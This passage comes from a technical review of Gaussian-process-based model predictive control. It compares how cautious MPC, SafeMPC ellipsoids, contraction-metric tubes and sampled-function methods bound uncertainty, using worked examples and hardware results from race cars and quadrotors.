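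In the 2019 paper, Hewing and colleagues include the missing covariances in the linearised method, which makes the computation grow with the square of the horizon instead of linearly. Their correction was almost perfect for the constant offset but had significant errors when the unknown quantity multiplied the state. Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024) plan with several complete functions drawn from the GP in *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC*. In their 2025 review, Scampicchio and colleagues still describe the version that assumes independence as the most common formulation in applications.

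Replanning reduces the effect of understated uncertainty, since the drone in the crosswind never drifts for 25 steps without a correction. But it helps only while a correction is still possible. If a car enters a corner too fast because its plan understated the uncertainty, a new plan 20 ms later may not keep it on the road.

Cautious MPC has no proven limit on the risk of violating a constraint, even at a single step far into the plan, because it computes its safety margin from approximations of the mean and covariance whose accuracy is unknown. In 2017, Hewing and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen "computationally cheap and practical approximations at the cost of strict guarantees".

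### Robots, race cars and quadrotors

Ostafew and colleagues published early experiments on real vehicles in 2016, using two controllers for path-following mobile robots. According to Hewing and colleagues, one used a GP to improve the dynamics model from measurements, and a variant also used the GP's confidence bounds to account for the remaining error.

In the 2017 paper, Hewing and colleagues raced miniature remote-controlled cars. The prior model was a standard car model with nonlinear tyre forces. The GP learned this model's errors in forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn, using those three quantities and the two control inputs as its inputs. The controller used the GP mean to correct only the forward speed and rate of turn, because the sideways speed was hard to estimate reliably and its error was generally small. It planned 30 steps of 20 ms, or 0.6 s ahead. The car first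 drove 20 laps with the prior model alone. That model was poorly tuned, so the car drove erratically and had several small collisions with the track boundary. The researchers then trained the GP on 325 data points from those laps and drove another 20.

| | Prior model only | With GP and margins |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap time | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average one-step prediction error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
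| Plans computed within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The average lap became almost 7% faster, and the driving was much more consistent. The old controller often reached higher top speeds but then had trouble braking for slow corners. Computation was also faster, even though a GP adds work. Hewing and colleagues attribute this mainly to the old controller's frequent large changes of plan.

To avoid excessive caution, the researchers set the safety margins in this experiment at only one standard deviation and applied them only to the first 20 of the 30 steps. Even if the Gaussian prediction were exact, if the plan put the car right at the tightened boundary at some step, the car could have up to about a 16% chance of leaving the track at that step. The researchers also computed the covariances from the previous plan, held them fixed during the optimisation, and approximated the GP with ten representative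 points. The controller never enforced a strict probability limit, so the good results do not confirm one.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the better model and the margins, because the new controller added both. A run with the GP mean but without margins would have shown how much of the improvement came from the margins. Kabzan and colleagues continued the work on autonomous racing in 2019, again with a GP that learned the error of a simpler car model.

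Torrente, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven MPC for Quadrotors*, built on both racing controllers to fly a 0.8 kg quadrotor at up to 14 m/s. At these speeds, air resistance pushes the vehicle far off its planned path. They trained one GP per body axis, each on only 20 data points, to predict the acceleration error from the speed along that axis. Using so few points kept the optimisation time to about 4 ms in simulation, compared with 1.3 ms without the GPs.

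In simulation at 12 m/s, the GP reduced the position error on a circle from 338 to 28 mm, while a linear drag model reduced it to 93 mm. The gains on the real quadrotor were smaller. On the circle, the error fell from 320 mm to 173 mm with a GP trained on the circle, 141 mm with one trained on a figure of eight, and 168 mm with the linear drag model. On the figure of eight, the two GPs reduced the error from 396 mm to 254 and 266 mm, and the drag model reduced it to 269 mm. The GP therefore also worked on a path it had not been trained on, but it was only slightly better than the much simpler drag model.

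The GP had a clearer advantage when a flat board attached to the quadrotor made the drag strongly nonlinear. Between 8 and 10 m/s, it reduced the error from 0.91 to 0.38 m, while the quadrotor with the linear model crashed. Without the board and below 2 m/s, however, the GP increased the error from 0.087 to 0.109 m.

These flights provide good evidence that a GP can improve tracking in real time, but almost none about cautious control, because Torrente and colleagues flew without obstacles and did not use the GP's predicted covariance. They left flight near obstacles, where the uncertainty would matter, to future work.

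### What the tests can establish

Scampicchio and colleagues found that many applications ignore the covariance and apply the state constraints to the predicted mean alone. Among controllers that keep updating a GP during operation, they found successful simulations and experiments but, with few exceptions, no rigorous analysis. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* likewise notes that GP-based MPC has succeeded on various robots but generally lacks guarantees on constraint satisfaction.

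Hardware tests can show that the computation is fast enough, that the learned correction works with real sensors and delays, and that the vehicle performs better than before. They are much weaker evidence of a low failure rate. If a car completed 20 independent laps without a collision, a true collision rate of 14% per lap would still be compatible with that record at 95% confidence. The laps would also share one track, one surface and one set of training data, so even many more laps would provide little evidence about driving on a wet road.

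The usual check of the uncertainty is also incomplete, because it covers only one step and the error from assuming independence first appears at the second. Hewing and colleagues, for example, found that the measured one-step error in the rate of turn matched the GP's two-standard-deviation band well. A stronger test would feed the recorded inputs through the covariance recursion and compare the predictions 20 or 30 steps ahead with the recorded states. In the integrator example with an actual offset of 0.02, every one-step error would look unremarkable, but every 25-step prediction would miss by 0.5, five times its predicted standard deviation.

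## Ellipsoids that contain every predicted state

Prajapat and colleagues observe that most approximations of the reachable set in GP-based MPC are either overly conservative or undermine the safety guarantee. The Gaussian recursion of cautious MPC undermines the guarantee because it can understate how far the state may stray. Koller and colleagues accept some conservatism instead. For every step of a plan, their algorithm, SafeMPC, computes a set of states rather than a probability distribution over them. This set must contain the true state as long as g stays inside the band μ ± βσ.

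These sets are ellipsoids. An ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q contains every x for which

(x − p)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − p) ≤ 1.

An ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q has half-axes equal to the square roots of the eigenvalues of Q. In two dimensions, a diagonal Q with entries 0.09 and 0.01 describes an ellipse with half-axes of 0.3 and 0.1. Ellipsoids suit repeated prediction because a linear map A turns one ellipsoid into another, with centre Ap and shape matrix AQAᵀ. The description of each predicted set therefore stays the same size however many steps the plan has.

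### One prediction step

Suppose the current state has d components and lies in the ellipsoid (p, Q), and the controller applies a fixed input u. Nobody can compute the exact set of possible next states, since g is unknown. Koller and colleagues build an ellipsoid around that set as follows.

1. Linearise the prior model around the centre, so that h(x, u) ≈ h(p, u) + A(x − p), where A contains the derivatives of h with respect to the state. For component j, the error is at most L∇h,ⱼ‖x − p‖²/2. The constant L∇h,ⱼ limits how fast the gradient of that component can change.
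2. Add the GP mean at the centre, μ(p, u), as the estimate of g for the whole ellipsoid. At the centre, this estimate is wrong by at most βσⱼ(p, u). Between the centre and x, g can change by at most L_g‖x − p‖, where L_g is its Lipschitz constant.
3. Replace ‖x − p‖ by l, the largest distance from the centre to any point of the ellipsoid. The error in component j is then at most wⱼ = βσⱼ(p, u) + L_g l + L∇h,ⱼ l²/2. These half-widths define a box.
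4. Enclose the box in an ellipsoid with shape matrix Q₂ = d · diag(w₁², …, w_d²).
5. Add this ellipsoid to that of the linear prediction, which has centre h(p, u) + μ(p, u) and shape matrix Q₁ = AQAᵀ.

The sum in the last step consists of every point of one ellipsoid added to every point of the other. It is generally not an ellipsoid, but for any number c > 0 the ellipsoid with shape matrix

(1 + 1/c) Q₁ + (1 + c) Q₂

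contains it. Koller and colleagues choose c = √(tr Q₁ / tr Q₂), which makes the sum of the squared half-axes as small as possible. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

In this example, a vehicle's state is its position and speed, and steps are half a second apart, so the new position is the old one plus half the speed. The current ellipse has a half-width of 0.3 in position and 0.1 in speed, βσ is 0.04 for both components, and L_g is 0.1. The prior model is linear, so the curvature term vanishes. The largest distance l is 0.3, so both half-widths of the box are 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.07. The ellipsoid enclosing the box is a circle of radius 0.099. Adding it to the linear prediction gives a new ellipse with a half-width of 0.406 in position and 0.216 in speed. Adding the box instead would have given 0.374 and 0.170, so using ellipses increases the half-width by 9% in position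 and 27% in speed in a single step.

### Two corrections to the printed formulas

Both papers contain two slips in this derivation that matter when implementing it. They give the shape matrix for the box as √d · diag(w₁, …, w_d), but its diagonal entries are the half-axes of the correct ellipsoid, and a shape matrix needs their squares. The correct matrix is d · diag(w₁², …, w_d²). With this matrix, each of the d components of the box corner (w₁, …, w_d) contributes 1/d to the left side of the ellipsoid inequality, so the total is 1 and the corner lies on the surface.

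In the vehicle example, the printed matrix would give a circle of radius 0.315 instead of 0.099, which is larger than necessary but safe. With half-widths of 1, the same formula gives a radius of 1.19, which is unsafe because the corners of the box are 1.41 from the centre. Changing units from metres to centimetres can therefore make the printed formula go from safe to unsafe.

The papers also give the wrong formula for l, the largest distance from the centre. It should be the square root of the largest eigenvalue of Q, but they use the largest eigenvalue of Q⁻¹. For the ellipse above, the correct formula gives 0.3, whereas the printed one gives 100 and would give even larger values as the ellipse shrank. A more general formula earlier in both papers does include the square root. The containment result still holds after both corrections, because its proof requires only an ellipsoid that encloses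 the box and a valid bound on the distance.

### Why the true state stays inside

To predict several steps ahead, the planner starts from the measured state, which it treats as an ellipsoid of size zero, and uses each new ellipsoid as the input to the next step. Koller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true state lies in the predicted ellipsoid at every step of every plan the controller makes during operation. The ellipsoids must stay inside the allowed set X, because the error bounds apply only there.

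The argument is by induction. If the true state is in the current ellipsoid and g is within the band at the ellipsoid's centre, the derivation above shows that the next state is in the next ellipsoid. The only element of chance is whether g stays in the band, so a longer plan does not weaken the guarantee.

Unlike the Gaussian recursion, the induction also covers errors that repeat from step to step. For the drone in a steady crosswind, β = 2 gives a band that extends 0.04 to each side. If the designer knows that the offset is constant, L_g is zero and the set grows by 0.04 per step, to a half-width of 1.0 after 25 steps. This half-width equals two true standard deviations and is five times the recursion's margin.

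### Testing the constraints

A planner has to check that a whole ellipsoid, with its infinitely many points, satisfies the constraints. For a linear constraint aᵀx ≤ b this takes one line, because the largest value of aᵀx on the ellipsoid is known exactly. The constraint holds at every point if and only if

aᵀp + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b.

The square root is how far the ellipsoid extends from its centre in the direction of a. Cautious MPC uses the same form of condition, with q²Σ in place of Q, but its margin comes from an approximate covariance. The margin here covers every state consistent with the band.

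The allowed set X is a polytope, so the planner needs one such inequality for each face at each step. A box-shaped X in four dimensions has eight faces, which gives 40 inequalities for a five-step plan. The planner applies the same test to the safe set to check whether the last ellipsoid of a plan lies where the backup controller can take over.

### A one-dimensional example, with and without feedback

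In one dimension the ellipsoids are intervals, and neither the enclosure of the box nor the addition loses anything. Let the prior model be h(x, u) = 1.2x + u. Any deviation from the plan then grows by 20% per step, as it might for a pole that is starting to tip over. Let βσ be 0.04 everywhere along the plan, and let L_g be 0.1. The radius s of the interval follows

s(t+1) = 1.2 s(t) + 0.1 s(t) + 0.04.

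Starting from an exactly measured state, the radius is 0.362 after five steps. If the safe set has a half-width of 0.3 and the planner can steer the centre of the interval to the middle of the set, the whole interval lies inside the set at the end of a four-step plan but not a five-step one. An extra step gives the pole more time to return but also lets the uncertainty grow, so the best horizon in experiments need not be the longest.

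Better data that halve βσ to 0.02 also halve every radius, but even then only plans of up to six steps fit. The recursion amplifies errors in the initial measurement at every step. If the initial state is known only to within 0.01, the radius after five steps rises by 0.037.

Much of the growth comes from fixing the inputs in advance. Koller and colleagues therefore let the planned input depend on the state, as cautious MPC also does:

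u = k + K(x − p),

where k is the planned input at the centre and K is a feedback matrix that corrects deviations from it. The planner optimises k, while the designer fixes K beforehand. The matrix A in the prediction becomes A + BK, where B contains the derivatives of h with respect to the input. A suitable K pulls all the states in the ellipsoid towards the centre.

With K = −0.5, the slope in the example falls from 1.2 to 0.7. The Lipschitz term grows slightly, because g also depends on the input and the input now varies across the interval. A deviation of e in the state comes with a change of −0.5e in the input, and the combined distance is √1.25 · |e|, or about 1.118|e|. The recursion is now

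s(t+1) = 0.7 s(t) + 0.112 s(t) + 0.04.

| Step | Radius without feedback | Radius with K = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.099 |
| 4 | 0.247 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 0.362 | 0.138 |

With feedback, the radius never exceeds 0.213, so the uncertainty no longer limits the length of the plan. How well this works depends on the gain K. At K = −1.2, the feedback cancels the slope of the prior model, and the radius stays below 0.048. At K = −2.4, the controller overcorrects and the slope becomes −1.2, which amplifies deviations as much as a slope of 1.2. The larger input changes also raise the growth per step from 30% to 46%. In a system with many state components and few inputs, no choice of K cancels every deviation at once.

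Feedback also uses part of the available input. The possible inputs at each step form an ellipsoid with centre k and shape matrix KQKᵀ, and the planner applies the same linear test to it. In the example, the fifth input can differ from its planned value by up to 0.5 × 0.120 = 0.06, so k must stay at least that far from the actuator's limits. The prediction is valid only if the controller makes these corrections when it carries out the later steps of the plan.

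### Using the slope of the GP mean

The derivation so far treats the GP mean as constant across each ellipsoid, even though the GP also predicts how g changes with the state. In 2018, Koller and colleagues mentioned that linearising the mean could reduce the conservatism, but they left it out for clarity. Their 2019 paper works it out. The linear prediction now uses A + Aμ, where Aμ contains the derivatives of the GP mean with respect to the state. The half-widths of the remaining box become

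wⱼ = β(σⱼ(p, u) + L_σ l) + (L∇h,ⱼ + L∇μ,ⱼ) l²/2.

L_σ bounds how fast σ changes, and L∇μ,ⱼ bounds how fast the gradient of the mean changes. The rest of the construction stays the same.

This version can be tighter because it accounts for whether g rises or falls. The constant L_g only bounds how fast g can change in either direction, so the planner always adds it to the growth. A GP that has learned a restoring force has a negative slope, which partly cancels the slope of the prior model. In the one-dimensional example without feedback, suppose that the GP mean is flat and βσ is 0.04 at every state. The Lipschitz term then disappears and the radius after five steps is 0.298, so the five-step plan just fits in the safe set. If the mean has a constant slope of −0.05, the radius is 0.270, and if it rises at the maximum rate of 0.1, the radius is 0.362 again.

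The constants are also easier to obtain, because they describe h, μ and σ, which the designer can evaluate, whereas L_g describes the unknown function. Koller and colleagues suggest finding them by global optimisation. However, the constants of μ and σ change whenever the GP receives new data, so the controller would have to recompute them or use values that cover all later models. The method also still depends on the unknown norm bound B through β.

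This version is also not always tighter. For a squared-exponential kernel with prior variance a and length scale ℓ, the norm bound implies that L_g is at most B√a/ℓ. Close to an isolated and very precise measurement, σ rises from nearly zero at a rate of almost √a/ℓ, so the new term βL_σ is almost β√a/ℓ. In the earlier example with B = 2 and β = 7.4, this is 3.7 times the bound on L_g. Linearising the mean helps most when the data cover the region evenly, so that σ is both small and nearly constant. Koller and colleagues therefore say only that this version may be less conservative in many applications.

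### Where the ellipsoids become too large

A single Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest part of g anywhere in X. If a car's tyre forces change abruptly only at the limit of grip, the planner still allows for that rate of change on a straight road at low speed. The constant also ignores which state components matter. Consider six components that do not affect one another. Each has a slope of 0.8, a βσ of 0.04 and a model error with Lipschitz constant 0.1. Treated separately, each component stays within 0.4 of its prediction forever. The ellipsoidal method assumes that each model error may depend on all six components, and the box enclosure adds a factor of √6. The radius therefore follows

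s(t+1) = 0.8 s(t) + √6 (0.1 s(t) + 0.04),

which grows without limit because 0.8 + 0.1√6 is about 1.045. After ten steps the radius is 1.2, while no single component can really be more than 0.26 from its prediction.

The factor of √d appears whenever the planner encloses a box with equal half-widths in an ellipsoid. In two dimensions, the ellipse is 41% wider than the box along each axis. In six dimensions, the ellipsoid is 145% wider and has about 17 times the volume. Adding two ellipsoids can enlarge the set further, because their sum must also be enclosed in an ellipsoid. If one ellipse has horizontal and vertical half-axes of 0.3 and 0.1, and the other has 0.1 and 0.3, their true sum extends 0.4 along each axis, but the enclosing ellipse extends 0.447. The planner enlarges the set in these ways at every step, starting from the ellipsoid already enlarged at the previous step.

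The size of the predicted sets also depends on the choice of units, because the distance l combines metres, radians and metres per second in one number. Scaling the components so that deviations of similar size have similar consequences is a sensible precaution.

Linearisation causes the fastest growth. Its error increases with the square of the ellipsoid's size, and part of that size comes from earlier linearisation errors. Suppose the gradient of the prior model in the one-dimensional example has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which adds s²/2 to the radius at each step. Without feedback, this raises the radius after five steps only from 0.362 to 0.424, but after ten steps it raises it from 1.7 to 21.5. Feedback with K = −0.5 no longer keeps the radius bounded. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.2, the radius still levels off under this feedback, at 0.256. A small reduction in curvature or in βσ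 can therefore make long plans possible. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* also identifies accumulating linearisation error as a cause of exponential growth, and the ellipsoids diverged in its quadrotor simulation.

### Boxes and balls

Boxes and balls are simpler to store than ellipsoids, since for six state components a ball needs one number for its size, a box six and an ellipsoid 21. *Cao_OptimisticControl*, the code for Cao, Bloch and Coogan's article *An Optimistic Approach to Cost-Aware Predictive Control*, handles continuous-time systems with an unknown disturbance that depends on the state. Its controller avoids unsafe regions and observes the disturbance until it can reach a goal with high probability. The controller predicts boxes using mixed monotonicity, a property that separates the influences that push a state component up from those that push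 it down, so it can simulate the upper and lower corners of a box directly.

Polver (2026), in *Robust MPC formulations for perturbed constrained nonlinear systems*, also predicts boxes, with a separate constant Lᵢₐ for the effect of state component a on the predicted component i. The half-widths follow

sᵢ(t+1) = w̄ᵢ + Σₐ Lᵢₐ sₐ(t),

where w̄ᵢ is a fixed bound on the prediction error. For the six unconnected components above, most of the constants would be zero and the boxes would stay bounded. The designer can compute the whole sequence before the controller starts, because it does not depend on the plan. The price is that the boxes are no smaller in regions with plenty of data. A planner that uses βσ can choose a route through well-explored states and obtain narrower predictions there, whereas a planner with a fixed w̄ᵢ gains nothing from such a detour. In a simulated chemical reactor,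 Polver set the bounds from prediction errors on held-out data, so they have no stated probability of holding everywhere.

Boxes are poor bounds on the predicted states when the system rotates them. Suppose a stable linear system turns the state by 45° and shrinks it by 10% at each step. A square box becomes a tilted square, and the smallest upright box around it is 27% wider than the original. Repeating this at every step makes the predicted set grow exponentially, although every real deviation shrinks. An ellipsoid avoids this growth because it can turn with the system, so it shrinks by 10% at each step.

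Balls fail on a different kind of system, in which one component strongly affects another. For example, each component might halve at every step while the first also gains the full value of the second. A single step can stretch a deviation by a factor of at most 1.207, so after ten steps the ball has grown to 6.6 times its original radius, even though every real deviation has shrunk to less than 2% of the original radius. Ellipsoids avoid this error because the product AQAᵀ accounts for the direction of each deviation. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* warns of such exponential growth for both boxes and balls, and it classes a 2025 preprint of Polver's controller as a ball method.

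## Tighter bounds from contraction metrics and sampled models

The ellipsoids of SafeMPC can grow much faster than the true spread of states. Each prediction step adds a linearisation error to those of earlier steps. Each step also separately assumes the worst value of g inside the band, although g is a single fixed function. Two newer methods reduce this growth while keeping a safety guarantee. In *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, Dubied and colleagues avoid the accumulating linearisation error with a contraction metric, a measure of distance that the designer computes before the controller starts. Prajapat and colleagues avoid the repeated worst case by drawing whole functions from the GP and planning one input sequence that is safe for all of them.

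### Measuring distance so that deviations shrink

A good feedback controller eventually brings neighbouring trajectories together, but the ordinary distance between them can grow for a while first. This is why balls failed in the earlier example, where each step halves both state components and also adds the second's previous value to the first.

Giving the second component four times the weight solves the problem. Let e₁ and e₂ be the deviations in the two components. Under the distance √(e₁² + 16e₂²), every deviation shrinks by at least 36% per step. The states within distance s of the plan form an ellipse that extends s in the first component and s/4 in the second.

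For a constant matrix of weights M, the distance between a state x and a planned state p is √((x − p)ᵀM(x − p)). Dubied and colleagues allow M to vary with the state, since a fast car responds differently from a slow one. The distance is then the length of the shortest path from p to x, with each short piece of the path measured using the local M.

They work in continuous time, with dynamics of the form

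dx/dt = h(x, u) + b g(x) + e(x) d.

The known vector b specifies which state components the unknown g acts on, and d is a bounded disturbance, such as wind, with a known effect e(x). The matrix M is a contraction metric with rate ρ if some feedback controller satisfies

dM/dt + AᵀM + MA ⪯ −2ρM

for every allowed state and input, every disturbance, and every slope that g might have. Here A is the derivative of the dynamics with respect to the state, including the effects of the feedback and of the slope of g. The symbol ⪯ means that the left side minus the right side has no positive eigenvalue. With one state component and M = 1, the condition reduces to A ≤ −ρ, so small deviations die out at least as fast as e^(−ρt).

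The condition uses the exact derivative at every state, so no linearisation error builds up along the horizon, as it does in SafeMPC, which uses a linear model around the plan.

Designers can search for M and the feedback gain K together by rewriting the condition as linear matrix inequalities, a type of convex problem with reliable solvers. The search can fail because the chosen form of M and K is too simple, or because no suitable metric exists, in which case the method does not apply. For example, a stationary car cannot correct a small sideways offset by steering alone, so a set of allowed states that includes standstill has no contraction metric.

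### One equation for the size of the tube

The planner predicts a trajectory p(t) with the GP mean and surrounds it with a tube of radius s(t), measured in the new distance. Dubied and colleagues prove that the true state stays in the tube at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the tube stays within the constraints, starts large enough to contain the measured state and follows

ds/dt = −(ρ − L) s + G·w(p) + E.

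The terms are:

- ρ, the contraction rate, at which the feedback pulls the true state back towards the plan.
- L, a bound on how fast the effect of g can change with distance from the plan. It is the largest value of ‖M(x)^½ b g′ M(x′)^(−½)‖ over all allowed states x and x′ and all possible slopes g′.
- w(p) = βσ(p), the half-width of the GP's error band at the planned state.
- G, which converts an error in g into the new distance. It is the largest length of b under M.
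- E, the largest effect of the disturbance, also measured under M.

The equation follows from comparing the true g at the true state with the GP mean at the planned state. The change in g between the two states has an effect of at most L·s, and the error of the GP mean at the planned state has an effect of at most G·w. The disturbance adds at most E, and the feedback removes at least ρ·s. If g has several unknown components, each adds its own G·w term.

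Suppose ρ is 1 per second, L is 0.2, G·w is 0.10 and E is 0.02, so the total disturbance is 0.12. Starting from an exactly measured state, the radius is

s(t) = 0.15 (1 − e^(−0.8t)).

It reaches 0.083 after one second and never exceeds 0.15, however long the plan is. If L is 1.2 instead, g can change faster than the feedback can compensate, and the equation becomes ds/dt = 0.2s + 0.12. The radius is then 0.13 after one second, 1.0 after five and 3.8 after ten, and it grows without limit. More data can halve w, which lowers the limit in the stable case from 0.15 to 0.0875. In the unstable case, the radius grows more slowly with half the w, but still without limit.

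This equation appears to count the slope of g twice. The contraction condition already has to hold for every slope g might have, and the tube equation then subtracts L as well. The resulting tube is safe but probably wider than necessary. If ρ alone accounts for the slope, the tube in the example levels off at 0.12.

For each constraint, the designer computes a constant c in advance, and the planner keeps the planned trajectory at least c·s away from the limit. This margin also leaves room for the feedback corrections to the input that the controller must apply between plans. If M and K do not vary with the state, the correction is the usual K(x − p).

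Like a ball, the tube is sized by a single number at each step. It is still narrower in well-explored regions because w depends on the planned state. But L, G and E, like SafeMPC's Lipschitz constants, are worst-case values over the whole constraint set.

### The quadrotor comparison

Dubied and colleagues tested the tube on a simulated quadrotor flying over a hill in a vertical plane. The unknown g was the ground effect, a vertical force that becomes stronger near the ground. They trained the GP on 52 measurements, which left its uncertainty fairly low near the start and the target but higher around the hill. The planning horizon was 50 steps of 0.15 s, or 7.5 s. Computing the metric and the other constants before the flight took 5.5 minutes.

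They compared the safety margin that each method required on the horizontal position. With SafeMPC's ellipsoids, the margin grew exponentially and the computation diverged after about 1 s, or roughly seven of the 50 steps. The margin from the contraction tube stayed bounded over the whole horizon. A controller limited to a 1 s horizon might be unable to plan a flight around the hill. They also extended the method to a GP that keeps learning in flight.

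The comparison favours the tube in one respect. Dubied and colleagues took the bound that the method requires on the slope of g from the largest derivatives of the true function, which a real designer does not know. In practice the bound would have to come from the kernel and the norm bound B, as they suggest elsewhere in the paper, and it would usually be looser. A looser bound increases L and makes a contraction metric harder to find. The experiment therefore shows that the tube can remain bounded on a six-dimensional nonlinear system when the designer knows the slope of g well, but not how often this would happen with realistic prior knowledge.

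Statistics can replace some of the worst-case constants. *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026) keeps a contraction metric but sets the size of the predicted set at each step from a quantile of sampled values. Each set contains the state at its step with a chosen probability, which is weaker than a guarantee for the whole trajectory.

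### One function for the whole trajectory

A contraction tube still assumes that g can take its worst value at one moment and a different worst value at the next. This can be far too cautious. Consider

x(t+1) = −0.9 x(t) + g,

where g is an unknown constant between −0.1 and 0.1. A set-based prediction starting from x = 0 has a radius that follows s(t+1) = 0.9 s(t) + 0.1 and approaches 1. To push the state that far, g would have to change sign at every step. A constant g never moves the state more than 0.1 from zero, so the predicted set becomes ten times too wide. Changing the distance measure does not help, because the set allows for values of g that contradict each other.

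This effect depends on the system. If the factor is 1.2 instead of −0.9, the worst error sequence is constant, and the set-based prediction is exact.

Prajapat and colleagues handle both cases by simulating complete functions. Their 2024 method draws N functions g¹, …, gᴺ from the GP and discards any that it finds outside the band μ ± βσ. From the current state, it predicts one trajectory per function, using the same planned inputs for all of them:

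xⁱ(t+1) = h(xⁱ(t), u(t)) + gⁱ(xⁱ(t), u(t)), for i = 1, …, N.

The planner then looks for inputs that minimize the average cost while keeping all N trajectories within the constraints. For a car approaching a corner, some sampled functions might give the car more grip than expected and others less, and the plan has to keep it on the road under all of them.

Each trajectory must use the same function from start to finish. Drawing a new value of g at every step would repeat the Gaussian recursion's error of assuming independence between steps, and could again make the predicted spread far too small.

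### Drawing functions inside the optimiser

Forward sampling draws a function's values one at a time, only at the states and inputs that the planner visits. The whole function cannot be drawn in advance because it has infinitely many values, and the points that the planner will visit are not known beforehand. After each draw, the algorithm adds the value to the data as if it were a noise-free measurement and updates the GP before drawing the next one.

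Suppose a GP with a squared-exponential kernel has a prior variance of 1 and no data, and the first draw is 0.8. At a point one tenth of a length scale away, the updated GP has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so the next draw will be close to the first. A draw made without conditioning on the first would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The usual drawback of forward sampling is that it has to work through the trajectory one step at a time. Prajapat and colleagues avoid this by building it into sequential quadratic programming (SQP), a standard method for nonlinear planning problems. SQP starts from a guess of all states and inputs, linearises the dynamics around it, solves the simpler problem that results, and repeats with the improved guess. Each iteration involves these steps:

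1. Take the current guess for all N trajectories. The guess supplies every point at which the solver needs a value of g.
2. Draw the values and slopes of each sampled function at those points jointly. This is possible because the derivative of a GP is also Gaussian.
3. Solve the linearised problem and update the guess.
4. Keep the drawn values and slopes, so that the next iteration continues the same functions.

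The last step keeps the functions, and therefore the optimization problem, fixed across solver iterations. At convergence, each trajectory is exactly what one would get by simulating a single function drawn from the GP. To limit computation, the controller keeps only the most recently drawn values when it plans again from a new state, so the sampled functions may change from one plan to the next.

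*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an alternative that approximates the GP by a finite sum of random waves. Each draw is then a complete function that takes little compute to evaluate at any point, but the draws follow the GP's distribution only approximately.

Prajapat and colleagues compared three predictions for a simulated pendulum under the same inputs, over 31 steps of 15 ms. The controller had no prior model, only a GP trained on 45 data points that included slopes. Their reference was the region covered by 200,000 sampled functions. The Gaussian sets of cautious MPC, drawn at 2.5 standard deviations, were much too small, and SafeMPC's ellipsoids were much too large. The region spanned by 20 sampled functions came close to the reference.

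The region from 20 functions is still slightly too small, because it always lies inside the region that all possible functions would cover. For any single predicted quantity, such as the pendulum's speed at step 31, another random function has a 2/21 (9.5%) chance of falling outside the range of the first 20. The reference also comes from the GP, so the comparison tests how well each method propagates the GP's uncertainty, not how accurately the GP models the pendulum.

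In a second simulation, a car planning with 20 sampled functions overtook other vehicles without a collision. Neither simulation used a terminal constraint. The 2024 safety proof applies to a planner that checks every function in the band. For the sampled version, the paper proves only that some sampled values come arbitrarily close to the true ones as the number of samples N grows without limit, and it does not specify how many samples are enough.

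### How many samples are enough

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, provide that number. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one sampled function is within ε of the true g everywhere if

N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − e^(−(C + φ(ε)))).

The probability that a single draw is within ε of g is at least e^(−(C + φ(ε))). The term φ(ε) measures how rarely a random function stays within ε of its own mean everywhere. The term C accounts for the difference between g and the GP mean. It is an upper bound on half the squared norm of that difference, and the designer can compute it from B and the data.

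The proof bounds the probability that all N draws miss, which is at most (1 − q)ᴺ if each draw succeeds with probability at least q. The formula sets N large enough to bring this bound below δ/2, and the other δ/2 covers the possibility that C is too small. For δ = 0.01, this requires about 530 samples if q is 1% and 5.3 million if q is one in a million.

The theorem of Prajapat and colleagues treats g as one fixed function whose norm is at most B, as the error bounds behind SafeMPC do, and does not assume that g is a random draw from the GP. Scenario optimisation, an older sampling method that does rely on such an assumption, draws random cases from a distribution, finds a decision that is safe in all of them and concludes that a further case from the same distribution will probably also be safe.

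One close sample does not make the prediction exact, because a difference of up to ε remains and random disturbances push the state off course. The 2025 method therefore surrounds every sampled trajectory with balls. If the disturbance is at most w̄ and the combined error of ε + w̄ acts directly on the state, the radius after k steps is

(ε + w̄)(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)),

where L now limits how much the true dynamics can stretch a deviation in one step. The planner does not know which sample is the close one, so it requires all the trajectories and their balls to satisfy the constraints. The true state is then safe as well.

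The balls still grow exponentially if L is greater than 1, but they start from the small remaining error ε, whereas SafeMPC propagates the full width of the band. A feedback controller and a weighted distance can also reduce L, and according to the paper, a contraction metric would serve the same purpose. The two approaches in this section therefore combine well, with samples covering the model error and a contraction metric limiting the growth of the remaining error.

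The 2025 method also removes sampled functions during operation. After each step, it predicts each sample's trajectory again from the newly measured state. It discards a sample if the new prediction differs from the old one by more than is possible for a function within ε of g. A sample within ε of g is therefore never discarded.

### The price of a small ε

The required number of samples, N, rises steeply as ε falls. For a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν and a function of d inputs, the bound on N grows exponentially in (1/ε)^(d/ν). For the smoother squared-exponential kernel, the bound grows more slowly, but still faster than any fixed power of 1/ε. Adding inputs to g can therefore greatly increase the number of samples required.

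The norm bound B matters even more here than in the earlier methods. In the version of the theorem that *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses, the samples come from the GP prior, and C is B²/2 for each output. Raising B from 2 to 4 raises C from 2 to 8, which multiplies the number of samples by e⁶, or about 400. With four outputs, the exponents add, so the factor is about 26 billion. In the earlier worked case, the same change raised the multiplier β only from 7.4 to 9.4. Data reduce the problem by concentrating the samples around the GP mean.

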